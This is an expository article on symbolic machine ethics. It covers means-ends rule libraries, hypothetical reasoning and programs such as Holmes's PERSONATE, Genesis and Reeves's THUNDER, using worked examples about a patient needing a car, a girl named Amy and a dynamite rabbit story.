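# Machine ethics with hypothetical reasoning and libraries of commonsense means-ends rules

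## What these systems do and the ideas they rest on

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to give machines some capacity for moral reasoning. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, define it as concerned with how machines' behaviour affects human users and other machines. Research on AI safety and algorithmic fairness shares much of that concern. Stenseke explains in *How to build nice robots* (2025) that machine ethics differs from these fields in its idea that an explicitly moral machine might itself remedy some of the ethical problems AI raises. The work needs both programmers and moral philosophers, and Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, urged each group to respect the other's expertise.

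"Explicitly" here refers to one of four levels of ethical machine that the philosopher James Moor distinguished in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006). At the first level, a machine has an ethical impact although nothing in its software concerns ethics, as when an assembly-line robot replaces a worker. An aircraft autopilot is implicitly ethical, because its designers built it to get passengers down safely. An explicit ethical agent makes decisions using moral premises that a reader can find in its program. A full ethical agent, the top level, also has consciousness and free will, and at present only people qualify.

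Programs that judge an act by working out what else the agent could have done are explicit ethical agents. The ones covered here are symbolic, meaning that they store facts and rules in a form that a program can reason over and a person can read. If such a program judges an act to be wrong, its user can trace the rule responsible and change it. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce text, contains no such list of rules. Whatever it learned in training about cars and ambulances, for example, is spread across a vast number of numerical weights.

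Builders of symbolic systems mostly work top-down, choosing the moral principles and writing them in. Others work bottom-up, letting a system learn from examples, or mix the two. Tolmeijer and colleagues found 48 ethical machines across all these approaches in 49 papers, excluding theses and whole books. Stenseke instead sorts the field by technique into "causal engines" that predict outcomes and choose the best, "rule-followers" that check acts against duties, and "moral learners" that acquire good dispositions through experience. A program that stores rules about the effects of acts is partly a causal engine. It is often a rule-follower too, since its builders may forbid certain ways of reaching a good result.

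Some ethicists doubt that anyone needs such machines. According to Stenseke, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argue that a heart monitor does its job in a morally charged setting without reasoning about right and wrong, and that engineers can prevent harm by making machines safe. They also argue that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason. Stenseke accepts much of this but still sees value in building such machines, because a programmer has to spell out assumptions that a philosopher can leave unstated, such as what counts as harm in "do no harm". Holmes (2021) had a similar aim in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Computing moral hypotheticals*. He wanted to explain how people judge, and built a program that evaluates short stories to do so. A model of human judgement succeeds if it judges as people do, mistakes included, whereas a program that controls a robot has to judge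 correctly.

### A patient, a car and thirty minutes

This example, including its numbers, is invented to clarify the terms. A patient must reach hospital within 30 minutes, and the agent can do one of the following.

| What the agent does | Probability that the patient arrives in time | What happens to the car's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Calls an ambulance | 0.6 | Nothing |
| Takes a parked car without asking | 1 | He is stranded |
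| Threatens the owner until he hands over the keys | 1 | He is frightened and stranded |

A method is an action, or a sequence of actions, that can bring about a goal. Calling the ambulance is a method, and so is threatening the owner and then driving off in his car. A means-ends rule records that a method, under stated conditions, brings about a goal, together with the method's known side-effects. For the parked car it might read:

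```
method:       take a parked car without asking
conditions:   a car is within reach; the agent can start and drive it
goal:         the patient reaches hospital in time
side-effect:  the owner is stranded
```

The library is the collection of means-ends rules that a system consults. A program can look up methods for achieving a goal, or it can start with a method that a character in a story has used and look up what the character was probably after and what else the method causes. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, held in *Part VI. Common Sense* that few fragments of knowledge are useful without a link to reasons or goals for using them. His examples are everyday rules with the reason attached, such as that people usually go indoors when it rains because they do not like to get wet.

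A side-effect is a result of a method that is neither the goal nor needed to reach it. If someone takes a car to transport a patient, stranding the car's owner is a side-effect, since the patient would arrive just as fast if the owner had a second car around the corner. If the owner is threatened into giving up his keys, his fear is not a side-effect, because without it he would keep them.

To derive such results, a system also needs background knowledge, the non-moral facts and causal rules from which it works out consequences. For example, a person without his car may have no way home. Most of these rules have exceptions. An ambulance comes when somebody calls it, unless the bridge is down. A default rule normally holds, but the program stops applying it once it knows of an exception. In ordinary deductive logic, by contrast, a new fact can add conclusions but never remove one.

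A hypothetical is a course of events that did not happen, or has not happened yet, described for comparison. Before the agent acts, every row of the table is a hypothetical. Once the agent has taken the car, the ambulance call becomes a counterfactual, a hypothetical that contradicts the known facts. If the agent had called an ambulance, the patient would have had a 0.6 chance of arriving in time.

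### Why moral judgement seems to need hypotheticals

Suppose a passer-by sees someone drive off in a stranger's car. It looks like theft. If she learns that a patient was lying on the back seat, she will probably forgive it, and if she then learns that an ambulance stood ready across the street, she may change her mind again. The driver's action is the same throughout, but her judgement of it changes with what she thinks the driver could have done instead.

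Holmes begins from judgements like hers. People forgive a harm that prevented a worse one, and they excuse a bad result if every alternative looked worse. They also blame someone who did nothing when helping was easy. Inaction is perhaps the clearest case, because a record of events contains no act to judge. An agent who stands beside the patient for half an hour has injured nobody, so he can be blamed only for not doing things he could have done.

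The problem of harm through inaction was familiar from fiction before anyone programmed a machine to handle it. *A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop, 1987), the magazine article that gave machine ethics its name, opens with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to allow a human being to come to harm. A robot could avoid injuring people by checking its own movements, but to avoid allowing harm it would need to know which helpful actions were open to it. Tolmeijer and colleagues raise a similar issue about some authors' proposal that machines hold back wherever people disagree about the right course. They note that a decision to hold back also has a moral side, as the debate over active and passive euthanasia shows.

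Byrne (2022), in *Making Ethics*, disputes that alternatives matter this much. In Byrne's example of a broken window, the morally important question is whether a woman named Annie broke it, not whether it would have stayed whole without her. The point is clearer if Annie threw a stone and a second stone was already in the air behind it. She broke the window, but a program that only compared outcomes would find that her throw made no difference, and so would not hold her responsible. This is a good reason to track what the agent did and how, alongside the comparison. It is a weaker reason to drop the comparison, because the ambulance across the street still bears on how harshly to judge a driver who took the car.

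Programmers of such systems most often draw on two ethical theories, which differ in how they use alternatives. Under consequentialism, whether an act is right depends on its outcomes, usually on how much well-being it produces. Judging an act therefore requires comparing it with the alternatives, because it is right only if nothing else the agent could have done would have turned out better.

Deontology is the view that an act is right or wrong depending on whether it conforms to duties or rules, such as a duty not to threaten people. On this view, an act can be wrong even when it leads to the best available outcome.

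A strict deontological program could thus reject the threat without considering the ambulance. If its rule were about harm used as a means, it would still need hypothetical reasoning to determine whether the plan could have worked without the owner's fear.

### Goal hierarchies and the 1987 suggestion

Programs that reason from stored beliefs and goals are older than machine ethics. From the late 1950s, the psychologist Robert Abelson and his students worked on an "ideology machine", which, as Wardrip-Fruin recounts in *EP 4.3* (2008), combined a stock of cold-war beliefs with operations on them. Jaime Carbonell, who later wrote his doctoral thesis at Yale under Abelson and others, built POLITICS, a program that interpreted short accounts of international conflicts from a chosen ideological standpoint. Carbonell (1979), in *The Counterplanning Process*, represented an ideology as a hierarchy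 of goals ranked by importance, in which lesser goals may serve greater ones. His American conservative put the containment of communism first, treated a strong defence as a means to it, and ascribed the goal of world domination to the Soviet Union. His American liberal ascribed the goal of world peace to both countries and ranked humanitarian goals above a strong defence. Both used the same reasoning procedure. When Carbonell gave the conservative version the news that Congress was likely to approve the Panama Canal treaty, it inferred that the United States would lose the canal and, with it, some military strength. It then constructed a hypothetical in which Russia gained control of Panama, and recommended a vote against the treaty to prevent this. The program had no absolute measure of how likely the takeover was; it represented only that some plans make an outcome more or less probable.

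Nothing in this machinery was moral as such. Carbonell found that about forty general strategies covered most conflicts between goals. One is to threaten something a rival values more than the goal in dispute, so that the rival gives way. In the hospital case, that strategy leads to the threat against the car's owner, because the threat is likely to work. *Where Do Goals Come From* (Carbonell, 1982) does include living by a society's morals, along with obeying its laws and seeking status, among the goals that the society teaches or imposes on its members. Waldrop thought Carbonell's hierarchies gave a glimpse of how computers might make ethical choices. He suggested that somebody might formulate a hierarchy of goals that embody ethical concepts, and thought the hard part would be saying precisely what those concepts should be.

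A ranking that places not frightening people high enough can make a program give up the threat, but it does not record whether the fear was part of the plan or a side effect. Later programs added moral rules about plans themselves. *Computing Value Judgments During Story Understanding* (Reeves, 1989) presented THUNDER, which applies ethical and pragmatic rules to the plans of characters in stories. This line of work has continued. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) starts from the complaint that a voice assistant does not know that it should withhold the weather report while its owner is asleep, or why.

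### The working parts

A program of this kind starts with a library of means-ends rules. For the hospital case, the library needs a rule for each method, including its side effects. If the programmer leaves out the fact that taking the car strands its owner, taking the car will appear to have no downside, and the program's later moral reasoning can't correct the omission.

The program generates alternatives from the rules by looking for methods that reach the same goal and whose conditions hold. The hospital case came with its options already listed, as is normal in machine ethics. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, observes that the field has concentrated on choosing the right behaviour once someone has supplied a well-formed moral problem, and warns that people may also deceive the machine about the situation it is in. A program with a library must formulate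 part of the problem itself. The table omits an option that would be obvious to a person, asking the owner to drive the patient, because the program can generate it only if the library holds a rule for it.

Next the program classifies each harm as a goal, a means or a side-effect. The owner's fear is a means, because the threat works by frightening him. Leaving him stranded is a side-effect of both ways of getting the car. The classification matters under the principle of double effect, which may permit a harm as a side-effect if the good outweighs it, but not as a goal or a means.

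The program then compares the outcomes. Taking the car without asking is better than threatening the owner, since either way the patient arrives in time and the owner is stranded, but the threat also causes fear. The ambulance is harder to rank because it spares the owner but leaves a 0.4 chance that the patient arrives late. The program therefore needs either an exchange rate between these harms or a way to choose without one. Holmes compares outcomes purely qualitatively and argues that many are incomparable, both in his program and in real life.

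These systems classify an action as permissible, impermissible, obligatory or not decidable. If a program gives enough weight to avoiding late arrival, it will classify taking someone else's car to get there on time as obligatory. An absolute rule against taking other people's property would make the same action impermissible. If the programmer has supplied neither a weight nor a rule that settles the conflict, the correct verdict is "not decidable".

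## A complete system: Holmes's program for moral hypotheticals

Holmes submitted *Computing moral hypotheticals* to MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science in September 2021, with Randall Davis as his advisor. The program he built for it reads short stories and judges what happens in them by constructing hypotheticals. Holmes writes in the abstract that such a program needs specialised knowledge to decide which alternatives are worth considering, a way to connect general knowledge about moral harms with the details of a particular story, and a way to compare outcomes.

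The abstract names several kinds of story but contains no worked example, library entry or verdict. *Character-building stories* (Holmes and Winston, 2017) includes a worked example and library entries for PERSONATE, an earlier program by Holmes that predicts what a character will do from what she did before and what she could have done instead. PERSONATE applies a library of means-ends rules to a story from beginning to end, but it does not decide whether an act was wrong. Holmes may also have changed any part of the design in the four years between the two programs.

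### Genesis, the system underneath

PERSONATE extends Genesis, the story-understanding system of Winston's group at MIT. Winston and Holmes (2018) explain in *The Genesis Enterprise* that Genesis takes stories of up to 100 sentences in simple English, including summaries of plays, fairy tales, accounts of international conflicts and creation myths of the Crow people. It translates each into an "inner story", a set of symbolic descriptions joined by links such as cause and time order. One description can contain another. In one of their examples, John thinks that a hawk will try to catch a squirrel. The hawk's attempt is part of the description of John's thought, so the program can distinguish it from an attempt that took place.

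Most stories leave out causes that a reader supplies without noticing. In a summary of *Macbeth*, Macbeth angers Macduff and Macduff kills him, and a reader assumes that the anger contributed to the killing. A rule that anger causes killing would be false, because Macduff does not always kill people who anger him. Genesis instead uses explanation rules to suggest anger as a possible reason for a killing already in the story.

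Some causal links have no explanation. In a Crow myth, Old Man Coyote makes the world from a handful of mud, and the narrator adds that the listener will never understand how. Winston's group gave Genesis a special relation for these links, which records that one thing led to another without specifying the steps between them. Winston and Holmes first noticed the need for it in the myths, then found similar links in all sorts of other stories.

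Genesis represents the story as a graph of the events in the text, the facts it infers and the causal links between them. It searches this graph for what Holmes and Winston call concept patterns, which are arrangements of events that amount to something recognisable. Revenge, for example, is a harm that leads, through any number of steps, to a harm in return. The story does not have to contain the word "revenge", and the two harms can be many sentences apart.

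A mental model in Genesis is a set of rules and concept patterns that represents the common sense of one kind of reader, and Genesis can switch between models. Winston and Holmes cite research in which people from China tended to explain violence by the situation, and people from American cultures by the violent person's character. A user who loads a model of each group in turn can get two explanations of the same killing. A killing explained by the situation may seem more excusable than one explained by character, so the moral judgements of a program built this way depend on which reader its programmer chose to model.

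Winston also worked with stories because of his "strong story hypothesis", which holds that the ability to tell, understand and recombine stories separates human intelligence from that of other primates. Most researchers who study story understanding think problem-solving makes it possible. Winston and Holmes think story understanding makes problem-solving possible, and they acknowledge that this puts them outside the mainstream. A program can judge hypotheticals whichever view is right, because it needs only a representation in which it can change an event and work out what follows.

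Holmes had already used Genesis for that purpose in his master's thesis, *Story-enabled hypothetical reasoning* (2017), where he added a program that answers what-if questions, a tool that compares two stories side by side and a procedure for evaluating moral character. The abilities he modelled included judging an action by its moral alternatives. Holmes and Winston mention two questions from their earlier work with Genesis. The first, about self-defence, was what would have happened if a character named Alex had not brandished a knife. The second, which changed the reader rather than the events, was how the 2007 cyberwar between Russia and Estonia would look to someone from Estonia.

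Self-defence appears again in the abstract of the doctoral thesis, but Genesis does not. Holmes describes himself on his MIT web page as part of the Genesis group, so the later program probably reuses some of Genesis, though neither source confirms it.

### Amy's story and two library entries

Holmes and Winston work through a story about a girl named Amy. At a playground she asks Jeff for the ball he is playing with, and he gives it to her. She plays with it until Teresa steals it. Amy then goes to the cafeteria, steals some food and gives it to her friend Kate, who has none. On her way home she passes a toy store that has a robot. The user asks the program what would happen if Amy wanted the robot.

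A person can see that the ball and the food bear on this question. If the story also included Amy riding home on a bike, a person would see that the ride did not, although the sentence about it might look much like the others. PERSONATE makes the distinction with means-ends rules. The example needs two, shown here in simplified form and with the report's terms for the parts:

```
name:        Theft
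goal:        A has the thing
conditions:  B has the thing
method:      A takes the thing from B

name:        Request
goal:        A has the thing
conditions:  B has the thing
method:      A asks B for the thing
```

The program first turns "Amy wants the robot" into the goal "Amy has the robot". It looks this goal up in the library and finds that Amy could take the robot or ask for it. It then goes through the story and uses the same rules in reverse, from methods to goals. It infers that Amy asked for the ball because she wanted the ball, that Teresa stole it for the same reason, and that Amy stole the food because she wanted the food. The last inference is presumably wrong, since Amy took the food for Kate. Holmes and Winston accept such mistakes because they intend this stage to imitate a reader's first, unreflective guess.

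These inferences are enough for a provisional answer with reasons. Amy may steal the robot, because she stole food from the cafeteria, or she may ask for it, because she asked Jeff for the ball. The program so far lacks any principle for choosing between them.

Neither rule lists side-effects. Instead, PERSONATE checks whether using a method would complete a concept pattern that represents a wrong. The pattern "Lawbreaking" is present whenever someone steals. "Theft for personal gain" also requires that the theft eventually lead to the thief enjoying the stolen thing. Keeping wrongs separate from methods saves labour, because the programmer defines each wrong once and the program can look for it in the consequences of any method. However, the program then needs background knowledge to connect the two. If it could not infer that having the ball would lead to Amy enjoying it, it would not recognise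 stealing the ball as theft for personal gain.

The example also shows how much depends on what is in the library. Amy has just passed a toy store, and many people would expect her to try to buy the robot. The characters that Holmes and Winston supply for this question know only Theft and Request, so they never consider buying it. The rules also treat asking a playmate for a ball, which often works, the same as asking a shop for a robot, which rarely does, because both count as asking someone who has the thing.

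### How the program uses what Amy did not do

To improve on its first guess, PERSONATE tries to work out what kind of person Amy is by choosing from a list of "personas". Each persona combines the means-ends rules that a type of character knows with the concept patterns that such a character refuses to take part in. Holmes and Winston supply four personas that concern obtaining things.

| Persona | Methods it knows | What it refuses to do |
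|---|---|---|
| Conformist | Theft, Request | Break the law |
| Thief | Theft | Nothing |
| Opportunist | Theft, Request | Nothing |
| Robin Hood | Theft, Request | Steal for personal gain |

The Conformist knows how to steal but never does it. The Thief is like a small child who has not learned any way of getting things except stealing. The program skips other personas, such as a Macbeth who knows that killing a king is a way to become king, because the question is about acquiring a robot.

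All four personas know at least one method that Amy used, so all four start as candidates. PERSONATE eliminates the Conformist because Amy broke the law by stealing the food. It eliminates the Thief because Amy got the ball by asking, which the Thief does not know how to do. This leaves the Opportunist and Robin Hood, who both know every method Amy used. The Opportunist is the simpler explanation because it involves no moral constraint.

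The program then constructs a hypothetical. For each method Amy used, it looks up other methods for the same goal and checks what would have happened if she had used them instead. Amy could have stolen the ball from Jeff and then enjoyed it, which would have been theft for personal gain. She asked for it instead, and the program treats this as a sign that she may have a rule against stealing for herself. It therefore prefers Robin Hood. Holmes and Winston defend this preference by arguing that a persona with constraints is easier to prove wrong. Amy had a chance to break Robin Hood's rule and did not, whereas nothing she did could have counted against an Opportunist in the same way.

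Robin Hood knows two ways to get the robot, asking for it and stealing it. Stealing it would be theft for personal gain, so PERSONATE removes that option and answers that Amy will ask for the robot.

Amy may have had other reasons for her restraint at the playground. Jeff may have been bigger than she was, or asking may have been less trouble. Holmes and Winston claim only that a character who passes up an alternative "may" have avoided it on principle. Their rules contain nothing about the risk or effort of a method, so the program cannot distinguish a principled child from a cautious one. More rules could reduce the problem, such as one stating that stealing from someone who is watching is risky.

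Teresa is harder to classify. She stole the ball and played with it herself, so she is neither a Conformist nor Robin Hood, but she could be a Thief or an Opportunist. When several personas remain, PERSONATE rules out a method only if all of them would refuse it. Neither of Teresa's remaining personas refuses anything, so the program would report that she might steal the robot or ask for it. A user who wants a single persona can have the program prefer the one with the fewest rules and constraints, which makes Teresa a Thief. Holmes and Winston describe this preference as potentially undesirable. In Teresa's case, it would mean concluding from one stolen ball that she does not know how to ask.

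PERSONATE gives weight to the wrongs a character avoided but has no heuristic that gives weight to whom she helped. Suppose the story began in the cafeteria, so that the reader knew only that Amy stole food for Kate. The program would still rule out the Conformist, but it would now keep the Thief, because stealing would be the only method Amy had used. Her alternative was to ask for the food, and since asking breaks no rule, she would get no credit for avoiding it. Nothing would favour Robin Hood, even though Amy would still have stolen on a friend's behalf, which is what makes her resemble him. The program would report that she might steal the robot or ask for it.

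### Which alternatives deserve consideration

A character could do countless things at any moment, so a program that examined every alternative would never finish. Amy, for example, could have sung to Jeff, climbed a tree or gone home. PERSONATE considers an alternative only if it would have served the same goal as something the character did, and only if that goal is of the kind the user asked about. It also considers alternatives only for the character named in the question. Holmes and Winston expect these limits to keep the search manageable in a larger library, because a program can index means-ends rules by their goals and skip rules for other goals. Other ways of generating alternatives, such as planning a sequence of actions from scratch, search more widely but require more computation.

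In his doctoral thesis, Holmes again asks what specialised knowledge people use to decide which alternatives to consider. He does not state his answer explicitly in the abstract. Means-ends rules are the obvious candidate, given his earlier work, but a moral judge would need to use them differently from PERSONATE in at least two situations.

PERSONATE has no starting point for judging inaction, because it begins with something a character did, infers the goal and then looks for other ways to reach it. In the hospital example, a bystander who watches the patient for half an hour has used no method, so there is no goal to infer. A program could instead begin with the patient's need to reach hospital, look up methods open to the bystander and find that he could have called an ambulance. Holmes set out to explain blame for inaction, among other judgements, so his later program needs some starting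 point of this kind.

In the other situation, a harmless alternative makes an act look worse. Amy could have asked the cafeteria for food before stealing it. PERSONATE considers this alternative but makes no use of it, because it finds nothing wrong with it and its heuristics only check for wrongs that Amy avoided. Someone judging the theft would pay close attention to the alternative. Amy had little excuse for stealing a meal if the staff would have given Kate one, and a better excuse if they would have refused. A program could use the same two library entries to reach either conclusion, but it would also need information about how the staff were likely to respond.

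PERSONATE's alternatives are also short, because every goal has to be reachable in one step. Its rules resemble the operators of STRIPS, a classic method of automated planning that chains actions together to reach a goal, but Holmes and Winston write theirs as English sentences with variables and do not chain them. A plan to frighten a car's owner, take his keys and drive off would have to go into the library as a single method. The program would then have no record of which step depended on the owner's fear, so it could not decide whether the fear was a means.

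### Connecting a general harm to a particular story

Holmes also set out to connect abstract knowledge about moral harms to the details of a story. Concept patterns are one way to do this, as PERSONATE shows. "Theft for personal gain" has variables for a thief, a victim and a thing. In the hypothetical about the ball, Amy is the thief, Jeff is the victim and the ball is the thing. The program also requires a chain of events leading from Amy's taking the ball to her enjoying it. If everything fits, the general idea of selfish theft becomes a claim about Amy and Jeff that a user can check line by line.

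The program uses what happens after an act to determine what kind of act it was. Amy's theft of food is lawbreaking whatever she does with the food, but it is theft for personal gain only if she enjoys the food herself. The program avoids that conclusion because she gives the food to Kate. The pattern does not include Amy's intentions. If she had stolen a sandwich for Kate, failed to find her and eaten it on the way home, the program could classify her as selfish because the theft led to her enjoying the sandwich. A rule about intentions would avoid this, but the program would have to infer Amy's intention from the story, and at the first stage it infers the wrong one for the food.

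A forbidden pattern also works as an absolute bar. Robin Hood will not steal for personal gain, however much he would gain and however little the victim would lose. PERSONATE discards methods that break a constraint and treats the rest as equally possible, so it never weighs one harm against another. This suits predictions about a character with firm principles, but it is no use when someone causes a harm to prevent a greater one, which is the first case Holmes lists in the thesis's abstract.

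### Comparing outcomes without numbers

For such cases, Holmes compares outcomes by breaking them down into their harmful components. This method needs no scores or exchange rates, and he considers it closer to what people do. It leaves many outcomes incomparable, whereas programs that assign a value and a probability to each outcome can rank any two, if someone can justify the values.

The abstract does not state his rule for comparing the components. A simple rule of this type, given here for illustration, is that one outcome is worse than another if it includes all of the other's harms and at least one more. In the hospital case, this rule ranks the threat as worse than quietly taking the car, but it cannot rank the ambulance against either.

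Breaking outcomes into components lets the rule rank some harms that seem too different to compare as wholes. Suppose one boy insults another, who replies by beating him up. If the insult humiliates and the beating both humiliates and injures, the beating includes everything harmful about the insult and adds to it. The program can then classify the reply as an escalation without having to calculate how many insults equal a beating.

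The same rule also leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked, and the share grows with the list of harms. With three kinds of harm there are eight possible outcomes, from no harm to all three, and the rule ranks 19 of the 28 pairs. In general, with *n* kinds of harm, it ranks 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ pairs out of 2ⁿ(2ⁿ − 1)/2. With five kinds that is 211 of 496 pairs, and with ten it is about one pair in nine. These figures are only a rough guide, because real stories do not contain every combination of harms equally often. Still, a more detailed list of harms describes each outcome more fairly but creates more ways for two outcomes to each include a harm the other lacks, which leaves them unranked.

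A program that cannot rank everything could still reach a verdict by classifying an act as impermissible only when an available alternative is definitely better. By that standard the threat would be impermissible, because the agent could have taken the car without frightening anyone. Calling the ambulance and quietly taking the car would both be permissible, since neither has a definitely better alternative. This standard might be too lenient. If the program did not rank injury against delay, breaking a stranger's arm to save someone a short wait would also be permissible. To avoid this, the programmer would need to record at least that a broken arm is worse than a short wait, and would be making a moral judgement with every such entry.

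### The examples in the doctoral thesis

Holmes lists five kinds of example as evidence of how much the system can explain: escalating revenge, slap-on-the-wrist, preventive harm, self-defence and counterfactual dilemma resolution. The abstract only names them, but most of the names suggest which hypothetical the program would need.

Preventive harm calls for a hypothetical most directly. If a woman pushes a man to the ground and he bruises his shoulder, it matters whether a car would otherwise have hit him. Self-defence requires the same comparison, except that the person harmed is also the source of the danger. In Alex's case, the earlier question of what would have happened without the knife also calls for a hypothetical. Escalating revenge requires comparing the retaliation with either the original harm or a milder response.

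A slap on the wrist is a punishment too light for the offence. A light punishment harms the offender less than a severe one, so a program that compared only those harms would always favour leniency. To reach the common judgment that the offender got off too easily, the program would have to do more than find the least harmful outcome. It would also have to compare the punishment with the harm he caused, or count the missing punishment as a wrong to the victim.

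"Counterfactual dilemma resolution" is less clear. It may refer to stories in which every option is bad and the program excuses a character because the alternatives were no better. This is one of the judgements Holmes mentions at the start of the abstract.

### Evidence that people judge this way

In the abstract, Holmes does not say how many stories he used, who wrote them, what he counted as success or whether the program failed on any. He also does not mention collecting people's judgements. He supports his theoretical claims with literature from cognitive science and philosophy, and uses the examples to show the system's range. The abstract therefore establishes that he built a program that handles several kinds of moral story, but not how accurate it is or whether it would handle stories by other people.

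The absence of test scores would be consistent with the Genesis group's outlook. Winston and Holmes want to explain how people understand stories, and they regard mechanisms that only help a program win contests as a distraction. They say they would compare Genesis with leading systems such as IBM's Watson if they wanted to improve question-answering software. They think public test sets and statistical comparisons should wait until other systems can do as many different things as Genesis on a single foundation. They compare Genesis to the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane, a prototype that was important because it flew.

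This is a reasonable position for an engineering prototype, but a weaker one for a theory of how people think. Such a theory predicts what people will conclude from a story, and researchers can test it by asking them. Holmes and Winston informally asked people about Amy's story, and most suggested that she might steal the robot because she had stolen before. PERSONATE's final answer is that she will ask for it. Holmes and Winston explain the difference by saying that people react quickly from precedent but judge more slowly when they have a reason to think harder, and the program models both. They also say that many people see Amy as a Robin Hood figure, but they adopt this reading "for the sake of argument" and report no numbers for either answer. The survey supports the program's first guess but doesn't show how many people would reach its final answer.

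Winston and Holmes address the worry that a model like theirs could be made to fit anything, using an analogy from the philosopher Clark Glymour. Ancient astronomers described the planets' paths with epicycles, which are circles moving on circles. Enough epicycles can approximate any path, even a square, so a model built from them doesn't explain why planets follow the paths they do. Winston and Holmes guard against this with what they call the computational-imperative principle: they add a mechanism to Genesis only if Genesis needs it to do something that people do instinctively, quickly or normally.

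The principle limits the machinery but not the library. Someone who dislikes the program's answer about Amy can add a Purchase rule, a new persona or a different definition of personal gain, and get another answer without changing the machinery. Each addition might be sensible, but if the same person writes the stories, the rules and the expected answers, a match between the program's answers and the expected ones is weak evidence that the program judges as people do. A better test would fix the library first and then use stories written by people who had never seen it.

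Holmes and Winston acknowledge that they have not reached that point. They wrote the list of personas by hand, though they imagine a later version that would extract character types from stories. Their program handles one distilled scenario, and they expect that a fuller description of a person would need many personas, which the character would adopt according to task and mood. They do not assume that scaling up to hundreds of unseen stories and dozens of personas would be easy. They also do not address how a program could discover new methods and constraints for itself, though they think this may involve gathering many separate everyday facts.

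## Writing down goals, methods and side-effects

The library entries in Amy's story contain only a goal, conditions and a method. To judge an act, a program also needs a record of the method's other effects and of when the rule fails. An entry for moral judgement therefore has five parts: goal, method, conditions, effects and exceptions.

### The hospital example as library entries

The three ways of getting the patient to hospital might look like this in a library. All three entries have the same goal, that the patient reaches hospital within 30 minutes.

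```
name:        Ambulance
conditions:  the agent has a phone
method:      call an ambulance
effects:     the patient reaches hospital (in time: probability 0.6)
exceptions:  the bridge is down

name:        Take the car
conditions:  a car is within reach; the agent can start and drive it
method:      take the car; drive the patient to hospital
effects:     the patient reaches hospital in time
             the owner is stranded
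exceptions:  the tank is empty
             the owner has a second car (cancels "stranded" only)

name:        Threaten the owner
conditions:  the owner is present and has the keys; the agent can drive
method:      1. threaten the owner
             2. take the keys from him
             3. drive the patient to hospital
effects:     of 1: the owner is afraid (step 2 needs this)
             of 3: the patient reaches hospital in time
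                   the owner is stranded
exceptions:  the owner does not believe the threat
```

The entries don't label any effect as a side-effect, because whether it is one depends on the agent's goal. Stranding the owner is a side-effect for someone who wants to save a patient, but it is the goal for someone who wants revenge. Given the agent's goal and a record of which steps need which effects, the program can work out the side-effects and use one entry for both agents. The entry for the threat therefore has numbered steps and a note that the second step needs the owner's fear.

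The program must establish that a rule's conditions hold before it uses the rule, but an exception, as in any default rule, blocks the rule only if the program has information that it applies. If "the bridge is open" were a condition, the program could not recommend an ambulance until it had checked the bridge. It would also have to check the ambulance's tyres, its fuel, the driver's health, and so on without end. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. Treating such possibilities as exceptions avoids the problem, but the program will sometimes be wrong.

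An exception can also cancel one effect and leave the others in place. For example, if the owner has a second car, taking the first no longer leaves the owner stranded, which strengthens the case for taking it.

### THUNDER: plans that list the goals they ruin

John Reeves developed THUNDER at the University of California, Los Angeles, between 1988 and 1991. The program reads short stories and answers questions about their ethics and themes. Its equivalent of a library entry is a plan schema, which records the plan's harms as a list of the goals it causes to fail. The schema for threatening someone, for example, includes damage to that person's goal of staying healthy. Threatening is part of the schema for bank robbery, so when THUNDER reads that John robbed a bank, it can infer that he endangered the bank's employees, although the sentence does not mention them.

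THUNDER evaluates these harms against a ranked list of values, which are important long-term goals. The top five are things people want to keep: health, freedom, possessions, self-esteem and the esteem of others. The rest are things people try to get, from love and friendship down to excitement and enjoyment. Eight rules turn facts about a plan into reasons for or against it. The pragmatic rules (P) mostly concern how well the plan works for the person carrying it out, and the ethical rules (E) mostly concern its effects on others.

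| Rule | What the plan does | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| P-1 | Achieves the value it serves | For |
| P-2 | Makes one of the planner's values fail | Against |
| P-3, P-4 | Does better or worse than a competing plan on a measure such as cost or risk | For if better, against if worse |
| E-1 | Achieves a value for someone else | For |
| E-2 | Makes someone else's value fail | Against |
| E-3, E-4 | Achieves one value while intentionally making another fail | For if the achieved value matters more, against if it matters less |

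Robbing a bank takes less time than working for the money, which counts in its favour under P-3, but the depositors lose their savings, which counts against it under E-2. Ethical reasons override pragmatic ones, so THUNDER concludes that the robbery is wrong.

Only P-3 and P-4 compare the plan with an alternative, and both are pragmatic rules. If John could easily have earned the money, the robbery might be a worse plan under these rules, but not a more unethical one. THUNDER mainly uses alternatives to explain why a character did wrong, by inferring that he thought the plan was the only way to get what he wanted, or easier than the other ways.

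In the four-sentence story that Reeves analyses most fully, two men on a hunting trip catch a live rabbit. For fun, they tie a stick of dynamite to it. They light the fuse and let the rabbit go, and it runs under their truck.

As Reeves describes it, THUNDER can already evaluate the first sentence, because the captured rabbit has lost its freedom. In the second sentence, it is not obvious how tying dynamite to a rabbit could be fun. The program has an entry for blowing things up, which explains the dynamite, but that plan produces a dead rabbit, not entertainment. It then searches for another entry that uses an explosion and finds one about people who enjoy watching animals die, which completes the plan it has to judge.

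In *Theme Construction from Belief Conflict and Resolution* (Reeves, 1992), rule E-4 condemns the hunters' plan because the men would achieve entertainment by intentionally destroying the rabbit's health, and health ranks higher than entertainment. THUNDER also finds a pragmatic reason against the plan: people who play with dynamite can get hurt. When the truck blows up, the program compares what the hunters lost with its earlier reasons for condemning the plan. It replaces the details with general terms, so that a dead rabbit and a wrecked truck both become "bad things", and derives three lessons: not to play with dynamite, not to harm others for entertainment, and not to harm others at all, since nobody would like it to happen to them.

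Reeves has a good argument for including ethics in the explanation. A program that treated the loss of the truck only as a planning failure would look for ways the hunters could have avoided it. The program might suggest that they break the rabbit's legs first, so it could not reach the truck.

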